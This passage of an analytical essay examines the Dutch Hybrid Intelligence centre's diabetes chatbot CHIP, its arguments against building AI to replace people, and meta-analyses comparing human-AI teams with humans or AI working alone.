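The centre's main health project applies both research themes to type 2 diabetes, which people can often prevent or ease by changing their lifestyle. The centre runs it with TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research. Dudzik, van der Waa and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Intelligence Supports Application Development for Diabetes Lifestyle Management*, describe three four-hour design sessions. Four AI researchers guided the participants, who were two general practitioners, two lifestyle coaches, three diabetes researchers, four representatives of healthcare IT companies and two interaction designers.

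No patient representatives took part, which Dudzik and colleagues call a major limitation. The participants agreed that designers often leave out patients and their families, and thought that designers overestimate how well patients can use such technology. They also noted conflicts of interest, since a healthcare provider may want to cut costs and a doctor to save time, and neither goal necessarily matches what the patient wants.

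The project has since produced CHIP, a research chatbot that den Hengst, Alaka and Kamphorst (2026) released as open-source software in *Collaborative hybrid intelligence platform CHIP*. It keeps medical knowledge and facts about the patient in knowledge graphs, which store information as links such as "patient – likes – cycling". When a patient writes a message, CHIP extracts such links and adds them to the graph. Rules then determine whether to ask a question or give advice, and a template turns the result into a sentence. For now only patients can use the chat, though doctors and carers may be able to use it later.

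This design makes faithful explanations easier, because a developer can look up the facts and rules behind the advice. Researchers can also replace the templates with a language model, such as Google's Gemini, to make the conversation more natural. The rules would still choose the advice, but the model could misstate the reason. Maaike de Boer, who co-leads the health project, argued in TNO's *Time setter story* (2026) that AI needs explicit knowledge as well as data, because models trained on data alone "cannot truly understand". The case for CHIP does not depend on that claim, because a doctor would want to check why a patient was given particular advice even if the model understood diabetes perfectly.

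Nobody appears to have tested CHIP with patients. Den Hengst and colleagues illustrate it with a dialogue they made up, and say the platform could support studies with real users. According to *Hybrid Intelligence for Healthcare*, a workshop page from the HI-TNO collaboration, the path from developing such systems to using them routinely is still long.

Related work on the project also relies on invented patients. *Coaching Diabetes Patients by Conversational AI through Event-centric Knowledge Graphs* (Vossen, 2026) presented conversations that GPT-4 wrote from patient profiles. Other language models extracted the patients' activities and symptoms, and rules placed them on a timeline. Of 2,376 time expressions, only 19 referred to a particular point in time, such as "today", while 1,019 were vague, such as "sometimes". A system could not reliably use records like these to tell a patient that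 they had been walking less since May.

The extraction can also go wrong in ways that matter for an explanation. In one conversation, the coach asks a patient called Ali whether he has been tracking what he eats, and the model records food tracking as a current habit before he answers. Ali then confirms that he does track it, but if he had said no, the system could have based its advice on a habit he did not have.

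Such mistakes would be more serious in a system that looks for lies. Several students have used CHIP to study how to detect patients who misreport their diet or exercise. *Detecting Patient Information Conflicts Through Conflict Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (van Paridon, 2025), one of these student projects, added a check for contradictions in what a patient has told the chatbot. But a contradiction may also mean that the patient's habits have changed or that the software misread a sentence. A system that treats it as dishonesty could lose the patient's trust, which it needs to give useful advice.

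Coaching software can also treat people unequally. Kamphorst and Anderson, in *E-coaching systems and social justice*, warn that some groups may have less access to it, face more pressure to use it or come to feel less competent because of it. Neerincx and colleagues point out that counterfactual explanations drawn from real clients' data may be worse for minorities whom the data represent poorly. Someone who collects enough of these explanations could also work out private facts about other clients. To protect privacy, they propose making each counterfactual general enough to fit at least *k* people. A higher *k* protects clients better but makes the explanation less specific, although they report that even small values can preserve privacy with little loss of quality.

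## The case against building AI to replace people

The centre's researchers have made both a modest and a stronger case against replacement. In 2020, Akata and colleagues wrote only that AI research should include systems that collaborate with people, instead of focusing mainly on systems that replace them. That position is compatible with expecting machines to overtake people at everything. Van Harmelen went further in 2023, telling Ammodo that the idea of machine intelligence eventually equalling human intelligence was "now outdated".

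He may have been rejecting the comparison between people and machines, though the remark sounds like a forecast that AGI will never arrive. In the same interview he called it obsolete to use human intelligence as the benchmark, because people and computers have different forms of intelligence. If that is what he meant, the remark would have little bearing on AGI, which depends on how much intellectual work AI can do without help, not on whether it thinks like a person.

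The centre's researchers give four main reasons against building AI to replace people: forecasts of replacement have failed, machines lack common sense and social skill, human and machine intelligence differ in kind and so complement each other, and machines should not rule people.

### Radiologists and self-driving cars

Van Harmelen opened his 2020 essay with predictions that he thought were far too optimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would soon read medical images better. In 2015 The Guardian predicted that its readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020. Van Harmelen later added, in a slide presentation, Elon Musk's 2015 guess that cars would be fully autonomous in about three years.

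Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more radiologists and still has too few, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Hinton has since said he was talking only about image analysis, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI.

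The number of radiologists is a poor test of how well AI reads scans, though. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. An ageing population also needs more scans. And radiologists advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures, so they would still have work even if software read every image.

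Van Harmelen's own expectation has held up better. He told Ammodo that radiologists would work with AI systems that make suggestions, and many now do. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, describes how AI can find abnormalities, measure tumours and draft interpretations, but warns that doctors cannot safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, worry that AI may be taking over the routine work that beginners used to learn from. If they are right, augmentation could gradually reduce the human expertise it depends on.

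Musk's forecast was wrong about the date. Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only inside its robotaxi zones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). In December, Musk was "99% confident" that unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth next year (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*).

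In other cars, a machine has already replaced the driver. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars averaged 3.9 million miles a week without a driver in spring 2026, and that Tesla's robotaxis covered 438,000 miles in Austin in one October week with no safety monitor aboard.

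So the failed forecasts mostly show that people are bad at predicting dates. Van Harmelen gave Ammodo an older example. In the 1960s, researchers expected a computer to beat the world chess champion within five years, and one eventually did in 1997.

### Common sense and differences in kind

Akata and colleagues called AI systems "idiots savants" that match human experts only in a very narrow range. In 2023 van Harmelen made a similar point with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for computers, and vice versa. His example was conversation, in which people adjust to each other and let each other finish.

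Language models have made this argument much weaker, because the same model can now hold a conversation, write software and solve research problems in mathematics. Its abilities are still uneven, and it can be right for the wrong reasons. The University of Groningen describes an experiment in which Bart Verheij, one of the agenda's authors, and his PhD student Cor Steging trained a model on examples they had generated from a rule of Dutch law on compensation for damage. The model got most answers right but did not learn the structure of the rule. Verheij concluded in 2023 that people had to stay involved "for now", but later generations of AI may not have the same weaknesses.

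Van Harmelen's essay compares human and artificial intelligence to two kinds of flight. Birds and aeroplanes fly very differently, so he thinks it makes little scientific sense to replace one with the other. But the analogy does not show that people and AI complement each other, since birds and aeroplanes fly differently without making up for each other's weaknesses.

Combining people and AI does sometimes work. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone, because the two made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. This is good evidence that doctors and AI complement each other in diagnosis, though pooling opinions is much simpler than the teamwork the agenda describes.

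The argument that machines should not rule people is about values, so better AI does not weaken it. Akata and colleagues want machines to challenge human thinking and help with biases, but not to take over decisions or replace human biases with their own. This principle does not tell developers which tasks to leave to people, because a machine can take over a task without ruling anyone, as a driverless taxi does. People can also hand over decisions while officially remaining in charge, as when a benefits official approves whatever the software recommends.

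### The science assistant

The agenda's imagined pharmaceutical assistant searches databases, emails researchers who wrote relevant papers, except those who work for competitors, and consults a similar system at a partner laboratory in China. The assistant does most of the searching, but a person provides the research question.

Van Harmelen still saw a similar division of labour halfway through the programme. He told VU Amsterdam that AI was already quite good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but "still can't formulate new hypotheses or design new experiments", though it might in the future. He also said that Google DeepMind's program for collaborating with scientists had arrived sooner than expected.

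Zamprogno, Tiddi and Verheij, in *Autonomous Research Assistants for Hybrid Intelligence*, reviewed 47 AI tools for researchers and found 17 that develop hypotheses and six that help with experiments. But developers usually tested the hypothesis tools by having them predict known hypotheses, which is not how scientists find new ones.

Newer work gives the machine a larger role by letting it help shape the research question, which the agenda's scenario left to the person. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) imagine a scientist who starts with only a broad interest in a biological mechanism. The AI proposes hypotheses, points out anomalies and suggests experiments, and the scientist may end up asking a different question. The paper cites recent research on AI for scientific discovery to support this hypothetical example.

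Van Harmelen's remark looks out of date for mathematics, where AI now solves research problems. To find a new proof, a mathematician has to guess what might work before proving it, which is close to forming a hypothesis.

Ordinary research may be harder for AI than mathematics because a computer can check a proof, but no program can reliably check whether a report focuses on what matters. A scientist may therefore still add a lot to a team with AI, though more by choosing questions and judging results than by supplying every new idea.

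### Do human–AI teams do better?

The most direct test of complementarity compares a team with each of its members. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments tested several conditions, so there were 370 comparisons in total.

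The researchers used Hedges' *g* to put results from different tasks on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the team did better. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

On average, teams did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). In other words, AI helped people, but there was no synergy on average. The results varied greatly:

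| Experiments | Team compared with the better of human and AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions, where people chose from fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creation, where people made something open-ended | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Person better than AI when working alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person when working alone | −0.54 |

In one set of experiments, people did two tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI. But people detected fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

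Most of these experiments predate the wide use of language models, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone. It shrank to −0.20 when the researchers left out eight unusual experiments.

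AI agents did nearly all the work of this second review, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each main stage, and a model from another company ran similar checks. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but the researchers say larger independent audits are still needed.

Supporters of HI can reply that most of these teams were not the kind they want to build. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average was positive (0.22), but with so few results that could easily be chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with more synergy, which is encouraging, but the researchers tested many factors and cannot say that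 the division caused the improvement.

The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, because it required a score for each working alone. This excludes the goals that are central to the agenda's definition of HI.

The review of research tools by Zamprogno and colleagues, who work at two of the centre's universities, also suggests that few developers have followed the agenda. They counted a tool as collaborative, adaptive, responsible or explainable if it had even one relevant feature. No tool had all four qualities, and 16 had none of them. In 31 tools, the user could do little more than start and stop the program, and only two tools could improve using direct feedback from a user.

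This reply explains why the average result does not refute the agenda, but it is not evidence that better-designed teams would succeed. HyEnA divided the work between people and software, but its developers never compared it with a modern language model working alone. Explanations, one of the four CARE themes, made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, teams outperformed people working alone by a wider margin when the AI gave explanations, but the researchers did not report a similar link with synergy.

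### The case for letting machines work alone

Advocates of automation can cite the same results. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person usually made the outcome worse. If AI keeps improving, this will be true of more tasks.

A system that waits for a person can also work only as fast as that person. An AI research assistant that needed no scientist could investigate thousands of compounds at once, while a competitor's assistant stopped to discuss each one. Companies might then choose autonomous systems to keep up, even if they would all prefer to keep people involved. Van Harmelen recognises that universities have little influence here. In *Interview with Frank van Harmelen on the Future of Generative AI* (Fill, Horkoff and colleagues, 2026), he says that a few profit-driven companies now produce all the innovations, and he fears that universities will never have enough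 capital to compete.

The benefits of autonomy may be larger too. Driver assistance helps people who can already drive, but a driverless taxi also helps a blind passenger. Medical AI that needed no doctor could help most in places with few doctors. Akata and colleagues justify HI partly by the need to address pandemics and climate change, but the seriousness of those problems is also a reason to want the fastest solution, whether or not it involves people.

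The centre accepts some automation. Van Harmelen told Ammodo that classroom robots can take over repetitive work, such as practising multiplication tables, so that teachers have more time for individual children. In the 2026 interview he says that he wants to choose what to buy himself, but would like an assistant to fill in the forms and make the payment.

He objects to autonomous agents mainly because they make mistakes, some of which nobody can undo. He calls current models "inherently unreliable" because they work with probabilities, and thinks it irresponsible to let them take potentially irreversible actions. Working with probabilities is not enough reason to rule out such actions, since people also make unpredictable mistakes and a good check can catch a machine's errors. For example, the program Lean can check a formal mathematical proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote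 it. But no such program can confirm that a user wanted an agent to delete a file or transfer money, so asking the user first is still a sensible precaution.

### Would people still take part if AI were better at everything?

Fourati and colleagues argue that in some activities they would. They distinguish three reasons for people to take part:

- **Complementarity.** People have abilities or perspectives that the AI lacks. Fourati and colleagues cite the Dutch agenda here, but accept that this reason may disappear as AI improves.
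- **Values and learning.** A doctor may have to approve a treatment because the doctor is responsible for it. A student has to work through a proof to learn from it. This reason lasts as long as people care about responsibility and learning.
- **Target emergence.** Sometimes people do not know exactly what they want until they see some options. Fourati and colleagues think that this is the strongest reason, because it does not depend on any weakness in the AI.

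Fourati and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop and, after seeing several versions, realises that they want a warm neighbourhood café. In their model, the next target depends on the whole history of the interaction, including the pictures the user has seen and the user's judgements of them. In ordinary optimisation, the target stays the same and each new picture gets closer to it.

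A very capable AI might predict the final choice and produce the café immediately. Fourati and colleagues reply that the user could still reject it, because the user has not made the comparisons that would have changed their mind. They also show in a simple model that the chance of predicting every step correctly falls exponentially as the conversation gets longer. A system that predicts each step with 90% accuracy, independently of the others, has about a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. However, an AI would not need to predict every step if different conversations led to the same café.

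The argument is convincing for some creative and scientific work, but it is a weaker case against replacing people than it may seem. Only the person whose wishes are still forming has to take part, so a café owner could develop a design with an AI and never hire a designer. The argument also does not apply when the goal is already clear, and Fourati and colleagues are happy to leave tasks such as formatting references to machines.

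### How ChatGPT changed the centre's views

Van Harmelen's expectations have changed more than his aims. A day before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, he reportedly said that natural conversation with AI about any question could be another ten years away. "We were dumbfounded," he recalls in VU Amsterdam's *The Open AI party is over, for now* (2025). He says he has since stopped making forecasts. His 2023 remark about machines never equalling people would contradict that if he meant it as a prediction.

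His view of language models is now mixed. He told Fill and colleagues that he always has Google's Gemini open in his browser, and he criticised colleagues for "GPT-bashing", meaning collecting a model's stupid answers to show that it is useless. He added that some good papers in his own field could have been written five years ago because they ignore what has changed. AI agents excite him as a scientist because they can act in the world and learn from the consequences, but they scare him as a citizen.

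He still wants to use symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit facts and rules, and to combine it with neural networks. A rule could then, for example, stop a medical system from ever prescribing a certain drug to a pregnant woman. Neural networks can also help symbolic AI, as when a language model drafts a first set of concepts from a collection of texts for experts to correct.

He also thinks that people and machines can collaborate only if they share a "conceptual space", a set of concepts that both can discuss and correct. He says neural networks completely lack this. That seems too strong, because people already correct language models in ordinary conversation and get useful work from them. Explicit concepts may still matter when a doctor or a judge needs to check exactly what a system's output means.

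Van Harmelen now goes further than the 2020 paper, which asked only for a larger share of research on AI that collaborates with people. In VU Amsterdam's *Frank van Harmelen in the Knowledge Graph Insights podcast* (2025), he says that all AI should collaborate with people and not replace them. This is a claim about what people should want, so progress in AI cannot refute it, but it makes the responsible part of CARE more important. He says this part has probably been the hardest of the four, because researchers have struggled to turn a team's shared norms into something a computer can use.
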